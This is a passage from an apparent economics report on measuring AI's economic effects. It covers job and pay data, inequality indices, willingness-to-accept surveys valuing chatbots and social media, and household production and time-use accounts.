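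US real GDP was much higher at the end of each of these declines than at the beginning. The industries were small, and customers spent the money they saved on other things. Diane Coyle gives two older examples in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Electricity generation makes up about 2 percent of British GDP and printing 0.5 percent, although the rest of the economy couldn't function without them. As AI gets cheaper, she expects its share of GDP to shrink in the same way.

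### Industries that chatbots have affected

Evidence from the years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is thinner. The most visible loser is the tutoring company Chegg, which sells help with homework. Its revenue fell 19 percent, from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024. The company blamed chatbots and the AI answers in Google's search results, but its sales had also been unusually high while students studied from home during the pandemic. Chegg's accounts show its lost sales, but nobody has a good count of how much homework help students now get from chatbots.

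The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared writers on the online marketplace Upwork with freelancers whose work was less exposed to ChatGPT. In the months after ChatGPT's release, the writers got about 2 percent fewer jobs and earned about 5 percent less. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of a general slump in freelance work, but the writers might have done worse than the other freelancers for reasons besides ChatGPT.

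Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions by how much people used Google Translate between 2010 and 2023. Translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less where use rose by one percentage point more. The study measured employment, not the amount of text people translated, which has almost certainly risen.

Sales of legal documents have not collapsed. LegalZoom, which sells standard documents and helps people set up companies, increased its revenue from $620 million in 2022 to $682 million in 2024, even though chatbots could already draft a simple will.

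Researchers have measured quantities more directly in two other fields. One is book publishing, where Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, whose work Imas summarises, found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but it rose among the top 1,000 releases each month in a category. They estimate that the wider choice could eventually raise readers' consumer surplus by 25 to 50 percent.

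The other field is breast-cancer screening. Imas describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, without more false alarms. Patients gain, but a public health service that kept the savings would add less to nominal GDP. In practice, though, radiologists have plenty of other work. Mihov says hospitals now need more of them, because doctors working with AI can handle many more images.

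### Pay, jobs and profits

American output per hour rose by 2.4 percent over the year, but hourly compensation rose by only 0.7 percent after inflation. Part of the gap arises because BLS adjusts pay for consumer prices and output for the prices of what businesses sell. But workers' share of output also fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Outside finance, companies' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent.

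AI can't be the main cause of the long decline in workers' share of income. *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026) collects figures showing that the share had already fallen by about four percentage points between 2000 and 2022.

Shareholders have gained most visibly. Knightley calculates that American households' financial assets grew from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, partly because technology stocks rose. The highest-income fifth of households owns 72 percent of the country's wealth, and the bottom three-fifths own 15 percent. Share prices reflect expected profits, so some of these gains may vanish if AI disappoints. But Knightley estimates that people who feel richer are already spending an extra $144 billion a year, or 0.44 percent of GDP.

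Young people seem to have lost the most. Kandasamy cites a finding from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent between November 2022 and December 2025. Firms mostly hired fewer newcomers rather than laying off existing staff. Another Dallas Fed study found that average weekly wages in the most exposed industries rose by 16.7 percent from autumn 2022, compared with 7.5 percent across the economy. Experienced workers may have received large raises, but the average would also rise if firms stopped hiring low-paid juniors.

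Layoff announcements are weaker evidence because companies choose which reason to give, and blaming AI can impress investors. American employers cited AI for 4,247 job cuts in 2023 and 54,836 in 2025. By August 2026, AI had been the most commonly cited reason for five months in a row, according to Knightley. But Mihov thinks some technology firms use AI as an excuse after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

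The most careful study of ordinary workers found almost no change in pay or hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and compared those who adopted chatbots with those who did not. Imas reports that two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent in either direction. Yet in firms that provided chatbots and training, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. The saved time did not lead to shorter recorded hours or higher pay, but it may have gone into other tasks or made the working day easier, which neither GDP nor payroll records would capture.

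### Workers' health and life satisfaction

Rania Gihleb and colleagues studied how industrial robots affect health by comparing American regions whose industries adopted them at different rates. In regions where exposure rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between regions, workers had about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 each year. The same regions had more deaths from drugs and alcohol. In Germany, where the researchers followed individual workers over time, an equivalent rise in exposure made jobs 4 percent less physically demanding and reduced disability by 5 percent. It had no clear effect on life satisfaction or mental health.

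Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani found much greater harm in the United States. Between 1993 and 2007, each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly four more per 100,000 women of that age. Their results cover everyone in a region, including people who lost their jobs, whereas the German results mostly concern people who remained in work. German workers also had stronger job protection, and their health insurance didn't depend on their employer.

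Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella studied AI's effects on workers using a German survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2000 and 2020. They compared workers in more and less exposed occupations before and after AI began to spread, and found no significant harm to life satisfaction or mental health. Workers in exposed occupations reported slightly better health, probably because their jobs became less physical. When the researchers instead used workers' own reports of their AI use, they found small declines in life and job satisfaction. Unhappy workers may notice AI more, so it is unclear whether AI caused these declines. The data also end before the release of chatbots like ChatGPT.

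Comparisons between exposed and unexposed groups show which group did worse, but not how the whole country would have fared without the technology. Suppose robots eliminate jobs in one region and make cars cheaper everywhere. Comparing regions would reveal the lost jobs but not the benefit of cheaper cars, because people in both regions can buy them. It can also miss a national loss, such as a general fall in spending. US national statistics include both local and nationwide effects, but we can't observe what those statistics would have been without AI. GDP can therefore rise while remaining lower than it would have been without automation, and no published series would show this.

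### Inequality and the GAGI index

Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, believes that AI may bring the biggest economic transformation in history yet barely show up in the statistics, while widening wealth inequality (Khanna, *Now you see it, now you don't*, June 2026). The gains from share ownership fit his prediction about inequality. AI investment already shows up clearly in GDP, but the benefits to people who use AI do not.

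Kandasamy proposes to track living standards with a Gini-adjusted GDP per capita index, or GAGI. The Gini coefficient, G, measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has it all. For each year he calculates

(1 − G) × real GDP per person / consumer price index

and divides the result by its value in 2010. A figure above 1 is supposed to mean that people are better off than in 2010 after allowing for inequality and inflation. In all seven large economies of the G7, the index has grown more slowly than GDP per person, and the gap has widened since 2022. It is largest in the United States.

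Kandasamy's formula has a serious flaw because it removes inflation twice. It divides real GDP, which is already adjusted for price changes, by consumer prices. Dividing nominal GDP by consumer prices would correct for differences between the prices of what a country produces and the prices of what its households buy, which is what he argues his formula does.

Inflation affects the index more than the inequality adjustment does. American inequality rose from 0.400 to 0.418 on the measure Kandasamy uses, which lowers the index by 3 percent. Inflation of 2 percent a year for 14 years lowers it by 24 percent, even if real incomes and inequality stay the same. The surge in inflation would therefore have widened the gap after 2022, with or without AI. Kandasamy expects the effect of his price adjustment to be minor but has not tested it.

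He acknowledges that his evidence does not show that AI caused the widening gap, which also coincided with the after-effects of the pandemic. The index would also miss much of what worries Spence, because it uses income inequality, whereas the gains from AI have so far gone largely into share values.

Kandasamy's comparison with Scandinavia is more informative than the index. Denmark has 274 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, Sweden 343 and the United States 295, but both Scandinavian countries have far lower inequality. Denmark spends about 2 percent of GDP on retraining and job placement, and its unemployment benefits replace 64 percent of lost pay. The US figures are 0.1 percent and 38 percent. The comparison shows that a country can have many robots and low inequality, but it can't establish how much such policies help, because these countries differ in many other ways.

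## Choice experiments: what people would need to be paid to give up free tools

Free tools barely show up in sales figures or payrolls, so economists estimate their value by offering people money to stop using them. Someone who turns down $50 to go without a chatbot for a month values that month of use at more than $50, even if they pay nothing for it. These experiments can help economists judge whether welfare is growing faster than real GDP.

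### How the experiments work

Researchers could ask people to name the smallest payment they would accept, but the answers tend to cluster at round numbers such as 50 and 100. A simpler method is to make each person a single offer. Researchers choose the sum at random and record the share of people who refuse each amount. They then fit a smooth curve to the results, usually of this form:

share refusing an offer of p = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^β)

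Here m is the median willingness to accept, the offer that half of users would refuse, and β measures how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The area under this curve is the average willingness to accept. This is consumer surplus, as in the ferry example, but with payments to stay away instead of fares.

People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Economists who study free tools generally prefer the higher figure, because users already have access.

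### Adding Facebook to GDP

In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that adds the benefits (the "B") of new and free goods to GDP. A 2023 draft of the paper calculates "total income" by adding what people spend to the extra income they would need to be equally well off without the free goods. A household that spends $50,000 a year and would need $500 to give up its free goods has a total income of $50,500. GDP-B growth is the growth in this total after removing inflation.

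They applied it to Facebook, which didn't exist in 2003. In 2016 and 2017 they offered 2,885 American users between $1 and $1,000 to give up Facebook for a month. The median user needed $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. Across 202 million users, that comes to $102 billion, which they added to the 2017 GDP of $19.39 trillion. With this addition, GDP-B grew by 29.50 percent between 2003 and 2017, compared with 28.82 percent for real GDP. The difference is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

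Their other method counts the consumer surplus from Facebook's arrival, as Hausman did for mobile phones. It requires the price at which nobody would have used Facebook, which was never observed. Real GDP grew by 1.83 percent a year over the period. Adding Facebook raises that to 1.84 percent if the price was $780 a year, 1.91 percent if it was $2,152 and 2.20 percent if it was $8,126. They prefer the estimate based on $2,152.

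Brynjolfsson and colleagues also show how GDP and consumer surplus can move in opposite directions. Suppose someone buys a $200 camera and a $300 phone one year, and the next year buys only a $300 phone with an equally good camera built in. Their spending falls by $200 and their surplus rises by the same amount. If they don't spend the $200 on something else, nominal GDP falls, and real GDP also falls if statisticians treat the two phones as the same.

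Adding Facebook to GDP was bound to raise growth, because Facebook is free and people value it. The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) objects that the benefits of other goods, which the researchers haven't valued in the same way, may have declined. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that GDP already records the fall in spending on products that free ones replace, but GDP doesn't record the surplus that disappears with those products. If a reader pays $10 a month for a local newspaper worth $30 to her and it closes, GDP falls by $10 a month and she loses $20 of surplus. She may then demand more to give up Facebook, since she has no newspaper to go back to, and GDP-B would count her greater dependence as a benefit.

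The researchers are now valuing a much wider range of products. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson 2025), a set of conference slides, describes surveys of about 33,000 Americans covering 264 ordinary items, from eggs to health insurance, as well as digital services. The surplus from 24 categories of digital services adds up to $900 a month, around 18 percent of average income. This total allows for overlap within a category, such as rival map apps, but not between categories. It could be too low, because losing social media hurts less if you still have messaging apps, so the loss from giving up both would be larger than the sum of the values people give for each separately. It could also be too high, because people may count the same evening of films twice, once when they value their video service and again when they value the device they watch it on.

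### Real and hypothetical offers

In the Facebook experiment, the researchers picked one participant in 200 at random and carried out that person's choice. Those picked who had accepted money had to stay off Facebook for 30 days, and the researchers checked when they last logged in. Nobody could gain by exaggerating, because each person faced only a yes-or-no choice that might be carried out.

The same team asked 213 students in the Netherlands for the smallest sum they would accept to go a month without their smartphone cameras. The researchers then selected one in 50 students and drew a random price for each. If the price was higher than the student's bid, they paid that price and covered the cameras with signed tape that broke if peeled off. The estimated median was €68 a month, although the data were consistent with anything from €34 to €137. The cameras in a leading phone cost about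 $20 to $35 to make.

Brynjolfsson reports that real offers to give up Facebook produced higher valuations than hypothetical ones, although economists worry that people exaggerate when an offer is only hypothetical. His largest study, done with Facebook's owner, Meta, covered about 40,000 users in 13 countries and carried out one in 50 of their choices. About 400 people were paid a total of about $20,000 to leave Facebook for a month. The median valuation was $31 a month, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. Hypothetical answers can therefore be too high or too low, and the Facebook result doesn't establish which is true for chatbots.

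### The generative AI surveys

The best-known estimates for AI come from hypothetical offers. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults who had used tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude at least once or twice. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Asking about all the tools together avoids counting the same value twice, once for ChatGPT and again for a rival that could replace it.

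| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable responses | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Mean × users, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |
| Median × users, per year | $4 billion | $16 billion |

The total rose by $56 billion in eight months. Higher valuations account for $31 billion of the increase and more users for $19 billion. The remaining $5 billion or so comes from the two combined, since the new users also had the higher valuations. In a July 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the total at $183 billion, 58 percent more than a year earlier. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so all the recent growth came from new users.

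Adding the year's increase of $67 billion to GDP would raise growth by about 0.2 percentage points. That is several times Facebook's yearly effect, but the two figures aren't comparable because Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the number of users by the median answer for Facebook and by the mean for AI. They used the median to keep extreme answers from dominating. With the median, AI would be worth only $16 billion a year. Facebook would be worth at least $480 billion a year with the mean, instead of $102 billion, because more than a fifth of its users refused $1,000 to give it up for a month.

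Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that generative AI was worth $97 billion a year to Americans. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* reports that they used the same mean of $98 as the later $116 billion estimate, with a count of 82 million users. The increase therefore reflects only a higher count of users.

### How much depends on a minority of users

The mean is the right average for calculating a total, but few users here place a value close to it on chatbots. Half of all users would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11. Only one curve of the form above fits both the published mean and the median for March 2026, and on that curve 29 percent of users would refuse $100. Those users account for about nine-tenths of the $172 billion.

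The evidence is thinnest for these high valuations. About 270 people received the $500 offer, and roughly 33 of them (12 percent) refused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap each person's valuation at $500, so the total may be too low if some of the 33 would have held out for thousands. But the same curve implies that about 17 percent of users would refuse $500, compared with the 12 percent who did, so it may also overstate how many people value AI very highly.

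The median is uncertain too. A small survey of 502 people in December 2024 put the median for all chatbots together at 52 cents, and by March 2026 it had risen more than twentyfold. In Brynjolfsson's wider surveys, from December 2024 and March 2025, the median for ChatGPT alone was $25 a month, about the same as for eating bananas. These results conflict, because nobody should value ChatGPT alone more highly than all chatbots together, and most people who use any chatbot use ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson calls the wider results very preliminary, and the mismatch suggests valuations depend heavily on the survey and its sample.

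Frequent use is the best predictor of a high valuation. Regular users' median was about $37 higher than infrequent users', after allowing for other differences. People who used AI at work, almost half of the sample, also valued it about $9 more. Work use complicates adding the surplus to GDP. If a freelance designer would refuse $200 to give up a chatbot for a month because it helps her earn an extra $200, those earnings are already in GDP. The survey can't separate them from the benefit of help with a recipe or a letter.

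The annual totals assume that people would need to be paid 12 times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that people would want more, but when they asked hypothetical questions about Facebook, people wanted only about 10 times as much for a year as for a month. Using 10 instead of 12 would make the March total $144 billion.

They also compare the surplus with what companies earn. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025, a small fraction of the $172 billion surplus. They see this as consistent with Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the social gains from major technologies. If every user valued AI only as much as the median user does, American users' surplus would about equal worldwide spending.

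Both figures measure gains to users, not society's net gain. Part of what users gain may be what sellers lose, as with the cheaper ferry. The AI surveys leave out losses to people such as Chegg's shareholders and freelance writers, as well as the profits of AI companies.

### New necessities

In *Unmeasured Gains and Losses from Technology*, Dean Baker accepts that official statistics miss the benefits of free music, reference works and remote work, but argues that they also miss new costs. Most Americans now need home internet, which often costs $80 a month or more. The consumer price index records changes in the price of a connection but not the new need for one. The same applies to smartphones. Baker thinks such losses could in some cases outweigh the unmeasured gains.

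Choice experiments can overstate the welfare gain from a tool that has become a necessity. Suppose a bank closes its branches and requires customers to log in with a smartphone. A customer who managed well without a smartphone ten years ago would now demand a large payment to give hers up. The payment correctly measures what she would lose today, but part of it is due to the branch closing, and she may be no better off than she was ten years ago.

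Habits can have a similar effect. In Brynjolfsson's surveys, cigarettes have one of the lowest median values but a high mean, because smokers would need a lot of money to go without them. He also cites a study by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that attributes 31 percent of social media use to a lack of self-control. The University of Cambridge's *How Should We Measure the Digital Economy?*, a summary of Brynjolfsson and Collis's work, notes that GDP-B, like GDP, leaves out possible harms such as addiction and damage to social cohesion.

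### Platforms that users would pay to shut down

In most of these experiments, each person decides whether to quit a tool while everyone else keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues also asked American college students what it would be worth to them if everybody quit together.

Each student first stated how much they would need to be paid to stay off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students then read about a larger study, which would take place if the researchers could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university. In one version, the researchers would pay the other participants to quit, and each student stated how much they would need to be paid to quit as well. In the other, one student would decide whether all the participants, including themselves, left the platform. That student could ask for money to agree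 to the shutdown or give up money to bring it about.

| Average value of four weeks on the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, if they quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users, if the researchers also pay other students to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Users, if everyone quits | −$24 | −$6 |
| Non-users, if all users quit | −$65 | −$39 |

A negative figure means students would pay to get rid of the platform. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Among users, 60 percent would have paid to shut down TikTok and 46 percent to shut down Instagram. Across users and non-users, the average value of TikTok was −$43, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

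Both answers make sense if being the only person off TikTok is worse than living without TikTok at all. Bursztyn and colleagues express this as

value of quitting alone = value of the platform's existence − welfare of a non-user

where they set welfare in a world without the platform to zero. For TikTok, 55 = −24 − (−79), so the average user would feel $79 worse off as the only one without it than if nobody had it. Asked why they still used platforms they would rather see disappear, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap.

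A repeat of the experiment with map apps tested whether students simply disliked technology companies. Students valued maps less when everyone would lose them, but the average stayed well above zero. For TikTok and Instagram, the difference between the valuations for quitting alone and for everyone quitting is also too large to come from the limits on students' answers. Students could not say they would pay to quit alone, since anyone can do that for free. But even if every student who wanted no payment had valued the platform at −$210, the average for quitting alone would still have been $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

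The exact averages are less certain. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who liked the platforms most may have been the most likely to refuse. About seven in ten participants were women. No shutdown took place because the researchers never recruited two-thirds of the students at any university, although students in the Instagram experiment had on average put the chance of one at 45 percent. The researchers also asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform. Only 33 percent said yes for TikTok, compared with the 60 percent who would have paid for a shutdown. For Instagram, 57 percent said yes, a larger share than would have paid.

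GDP-B would count TikTok as a gain of $55 a month for each of these users, even though the shutdown answers suggest that they would on average be better off if it didn't exist. The AI surveys have the same limitation, because each person imagines giving up chatbots while everyone else keeps them. A student who uses a chatbot mainly to keep up with classmates would report a high value for it, even if she would prefer that nobody in the class had one.

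### Harmful products that raise GDP

Paid products can also leave people worse off. If people pay for something that harms them, or advertisers pay to reach them through it, GDP can rise while welfare falls. Daron Acemoglu estimated how large this effect could be for AI.

The main estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) concerns ordinary cost savings. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each, so if AI cut the cost of 5 percent of the economy's tasks by a fifth, output would rise by about 1 percent. Acemoglu separately considers new AI products that manipulate people. Drawing on studies of social media, he finds that such products could raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent, according to the critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI*.

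These figures imply a net loss of 36 cents for every dollar the products add to GDP. If the loss were 10 cents on the dollar, welfare would fall by only 0.2 percent. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu gives no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that harmful new products will outweigh useful ones. He also leaves both harmful and useful new products out of his main estimate. The calculation therefore illustrates how large the gap could be, using an assumed amount of harmful output and a rate of harm taken from social media.

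## Time-use records: leisure and unpaid work

Choice experiments can put a value on free products, but much of what people do outside the market is unpaid work, such as cooking or looking after children. To value that work, and to find out whether machines have given people more free time, researchers need to know how people spend their days, which they usually learn from time diaries. In the American Time Use Survey, interviewers ask each participant what they did the previous day, activity by activity.

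Researchers then separate unpaid work from leisure by asking whether the household could pay someone else to do the activity, a test the economist Margaret Reid proposed in 1934. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) still uses her test, counting services that "could be produced by a third person hired on the market" and would be just as useful to the household. Cooking counts as production because someone else could do it for you, but eating does not. Gardening counts even if you enjoy it. ONS also counts driving yourself somewhere, even in a self-driving car, because someone has to supervise the car.

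### Turning hours into money

Bridgman, Craig and Kanal (2022), in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts*, used diaries to estimate that Americans did 308 billion hours of unpaid work in 2020. They priced each hour at $12.71, the average wage of paid household workers such as nannies, which gives $3.9 trillion. They added $1.4 trillion for the use of cars, appliances and other durable goods. The total of $5.3 trillion equaled 25 percent of GDP.

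An hour of unpaid work can be valued at its replacement cost, which is the wage of a worker hired to do it, or at its opportunity cost, which is what the person could have earned in that time. Suppose a programmer who earns $60 an hour and her retired neighbour each spend two hours cooking the same dinner, and a hired cook costs $15 an hour. At replacement cost, each person's cooking is worth $30. At opportunity cost, the programmer's is worth $120 and the neighbour's is worth whatever the neighbour could have earned in those two hours.

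| Value of two hours' cooking | Programmer | Retired neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | $30 | $30 |
| Opportunity cost | $120 | $0 |

Replacement cost values the programmer's and the neighbour's dinners equally, which suits a measure of production, though a professional cook might need only one hour to make either. Opportunity cost better reflects what the programmer gives up, but it values the neighbour's dinner at zero because he has no job. It would also halve the value of the programmer's dinner if automation cut her pay from $60 to $30 an hour.

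Both methods undervalue housework done with labour-saving machines. If a robot vacuum cleaner halves the time a family spends cleaning, the measured value of their cleaning falls by half, although the house is just as clean. ONS avoids this for some services by counting what households produce and applying a market price. It values laundry by the number of washes, so a faster machine doesn't change the result, but it still values cleaning by the hour.

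### The American and British accounts

The latest American account, *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman 2026), puts household production at 16 percent of "extended GDP" in 2024. Extended GDP includes household production, so this equals about 19 percent of ordinary GDP. Its share of consumption is larger, at 30 percent, because households produce only consumption services, while GDP also includes goods, investment and government services (BEA, *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics*).

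The British figure is far higher. ONS's *Household Satellite Account, UK*, released in November 2026, values unpaid services at £1.5 trillion in 2024, equal to 52 percent of GDP. Its provisional estimate for 2025 is the same share of GDP.

Differences in method explain at least part of the gap. The American account includes child care only when it is a parent's main activity, so it omits the roughly five hours a day that parents of children under 13 spent in 2019 looking after a child while doing something else. ONS instead values the time children spend outside schools, nurseries and other formal care at childminders' prices. It also values household travel using miles travelled and the prices of taxis and private vehicles. Transport came to £458 billion in 2024, about 30 percent of the British total, compared with 16 percent of the American one.

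Even within one country, the estimated value of unpaid work depends heavily on methodological decisions. In its previous release, ONS put unpaid services at 61 percent of GDP in 2023. It has since changed which goods it treats as inputs to unpaid work, which lowered its estimates for years going back to 2005. Some trends are also hard to interpret. The value of home cooking fell from 8.1 percent of GDP during the pandemic to 4.4 percent in 2024, largely because households consumed fewer calories. ONS bases this estimate on the weight of food households buy, so a family that eats less appears to produce less, even if its meals are better.

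Adding unpaid work to GDP changes measured long-run growth only a little. According to Bridgman and colleagues, American GDP grew by 6.3 percent a year between 1965 and 2020 before adjusting for inflation, and by 6.1 percent a year with household production included. Over the 55 years, GDP grew 28-fold and the wider total 26-fold. British GDP grew by 47 percent between 2014 and 2023, and by 46 percent with unpaid services included, according to figures the ONS published before its latest revision.

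These results make it hard to accept Wolfers's view that much of economic growth comes from families paying for what they used to do themselves. The American figures show that this shift did occur, but it inflated total growth by only about 10 percent over half a century. Valuing the lost housework at more than a nanny's wage would raise that figure. Bridgman finds that since 2003 households have still produced most of the cooking, transport and similar services they consume. He attributes the growth of paid services mainly to those that households had rarely provided for themselves, such as health care.

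Counting unpaid work can also make measured growth slower than GDP growth. ONS's gross inclusive income adds unpaid services and the benefits of nature to market output. It rose by 0.6 percent per person in 2025, while GDP rose by 0.9 percent, according to Financial News' *ONS halves data lag on broader income measure that trails GDP* (2026). The inclusive measure grew faster than GDP between 2005 and 2015 but has grown more slowly since. ONS attributes its weak recovery from the pandemic to unpaid work, which has barely grown since 2023.

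### When work crosses the production boundary

Pigou's housekeeper went from paid to unpaid work when she married, and technology can move work in either direction. Suppose one household pays $8 for a grocery delivery instead of spending an hour at the shops. Another stops paying a tax adviser $300 and does its own return in two hours with $1 of AI. The courier had no other paid work, and the adviser finds none. An hour of unpaid work counts as $15.

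| | Change in GDP | Change in household production | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery replaces the shopping trip | +$8 | −$15 | −$7 |
| AI replaces the adviser | −$299 | +$30 | −$269 |

Neither total is a good guide to welfare. The first household was happy to pay $8 to avoid the trip, so it is better off, but the total falls because its free hour isn't production. In the second case, the tax office receives the same return as before, but the total falls by $269, mainly because statisticians price the work at a cleaner's wage. If they priced the finished return at $300 instead, household production would rise by $299 and the total would stay the same, even though the adviser had lost her income.

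Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, think there is now more paid work that could move into the home. Eight kinds of paid service that households could often provide for themselves, including child care, home health care and food services, grew from about 11 percent of American jobs outside farming in 1990 to 15.7 percent in 2025. So far, though, this kind of paid work has grown despite decades of household machines and online services.

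A household account that left out a service would miss the change when people stopped buying that service and did the work themselves. Financial News reports that the ONS is reviewing its list of services because AI lets households do more of what they may once have bought.

### Working hours and leisure over the past century

In a 2020 study of the United States and other countries, Timo Boppart and Per Krusell found that paid working hours had fallen by slightly less than half a percent a year, roughly halving over 150 years.

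By one estimate, people took about a third of the past century's productivity gains as shorter hours and the rest as higher income. For example, if output per hour grows by 1.5 percent a year, hours fall by 0.5 percent a year and output per worker rises by 1 percent. After a century, each worker produces 2.7 times as much in about 40 percent fewer hours. If hours had stayed the same and each hour had been as productive, each worker would have produced 4.4 times as much. Real GDP therefore still grew, but more slowly than it could have, because people worked less. The extra time was a gain for those who wanted it.

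The share of productivity gains taken as shorter hours varies by country. American output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since 1947, so a decline in hours at Boppart and Krusell's rate would have offset only about a fifth of that growth.

Hours per worker also overstate the growth in free time, because they leave out housework, school and the large number of women who took paid jobs. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis included all of these in *A Century of Work and Leisure* (2009). They found that Americans aged 25 to 54 did about as much paid work at the end of the twentieth century as at the beginning, because women's hours rose as men's fell. Over the whole population, leisure increased by only four or five hours a week.

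Using time diaries, Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007) that American men gained six to nine hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and women gained four to eight. The ranges depend on whether activities such as sleep and child care count as leisure. Men gained time mostly by doing less paid work and women by doing less housework.

Joann Vanek reported in 1974 that American women without paid jobs spent about as many hours on housework in the 1960s as in the 1920s, which makes it harder to credit washing machines and vacuum cleaners for women's gains. Families had started washing clothes more often, so the machines gave them better results for the same effort. They also sent fewer clothes to commercial laundries, which moved some of the work from the market into the home.

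### AI at home

Surveys suggest that people use AI more at home than at work. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey by Bick and colleagues, which found that in late 2024, 33.7 percent of Americans had used generative AI outside work, while 26.4 percent of those with jobs had used it for work.

Blank and colleagues tried to measure how chatbots affect the way people spend their time, using browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Comparing users with non-users could mislead, because someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT and also spend more time online. So they looked at the websites each household visited in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and calculated how much of that browsing a chatbot could replace, which they called the household's exposure.

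Among the 42,886 households in the main comparison, a 2.7-fold increase in exposure raised the chance of having used ChatGPT by 1.9 percentage points and time on leisure websites by 2.9 percent. Time on "productive" sites, such as those for education and job search, did not change. If exposure affects leisure browsing only through ChatGPT, the effect of using it is 0.029 divided by 0.019, or about 1.5 on a logarithmic scale, which means about four and a half times as much leisure browsing.

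That is hard to believe as a typical effect. The method divides by the effect of exposure on ChatGPT use, which is so small that any error is multiplied about fiftyfold. If exposed households watched 1 percent more video for some unrelated reason, the estimate would be that ChatGPT had increased their leisure browsing by about 70 percent.

The records also don't show that ChatGPT users had more leisure overall. Their total time on home computers rose, and their time on productive sites did not fall, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something the researchers couldn't see. That may have been housework, or it may have been other leisure, such as television or videos on a phone.

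Blank and colleagues also estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient. They used changes in rainfall to estimate how households normally divide extra time online, then used a model in which they attributed the different pattern among ChatGPT users to greater efficiency. People used ChatGPT mostly around productive tasks, which supports the idea that it made those tasks more efficient, but the size of the gain depends on the model because they did not observe how many tasks people completed.

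Chatbots also offer limited help with the chores that take the most time. Coyle and colleagues compare what Americans ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, with how they spend their days. Education, household management and access to services such as banking make up a larger share of conversations than of people's time, while cooking and housework make up a smaller share. Cooking and housework account for 43 percent of the value added in American household production, compared with 18 percent for household management, so a large reduction in unpaid work would probably require robots.

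Hours, however, are a poor guide to how much people would value help from AI. Saving ten minutes on a confusing government form may be worth more to someone than saving an hour of gardening. *LifeVal* (2026), which tests AI models on everyday tasks, drew those tasks partly from American and international time diaries. It considers weighting each kind of task by the time it takes, but notes that sleeping and eating take up much of the day and AI can't do either for people.

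### AI and the working day

The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI shortens the working day. Jiang and colleagues (2025) used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure. They suggest that AI made an hour of these people's work more valuable, and that employers and customers often captured the gains when competition was strong. But exposed workers are mostly in offices and may have lengthened their days for other reasons, such as working from home.

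*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports, from a survey of workers, that using generative AI increased the share of work time spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. The paper attributes this to many workers having fixed targets and being able to relax once they have met them. Their output and recorded hours stay the same, so GDP is unchanged even though the job has become easier. The gain may not last if employers raise the targets.

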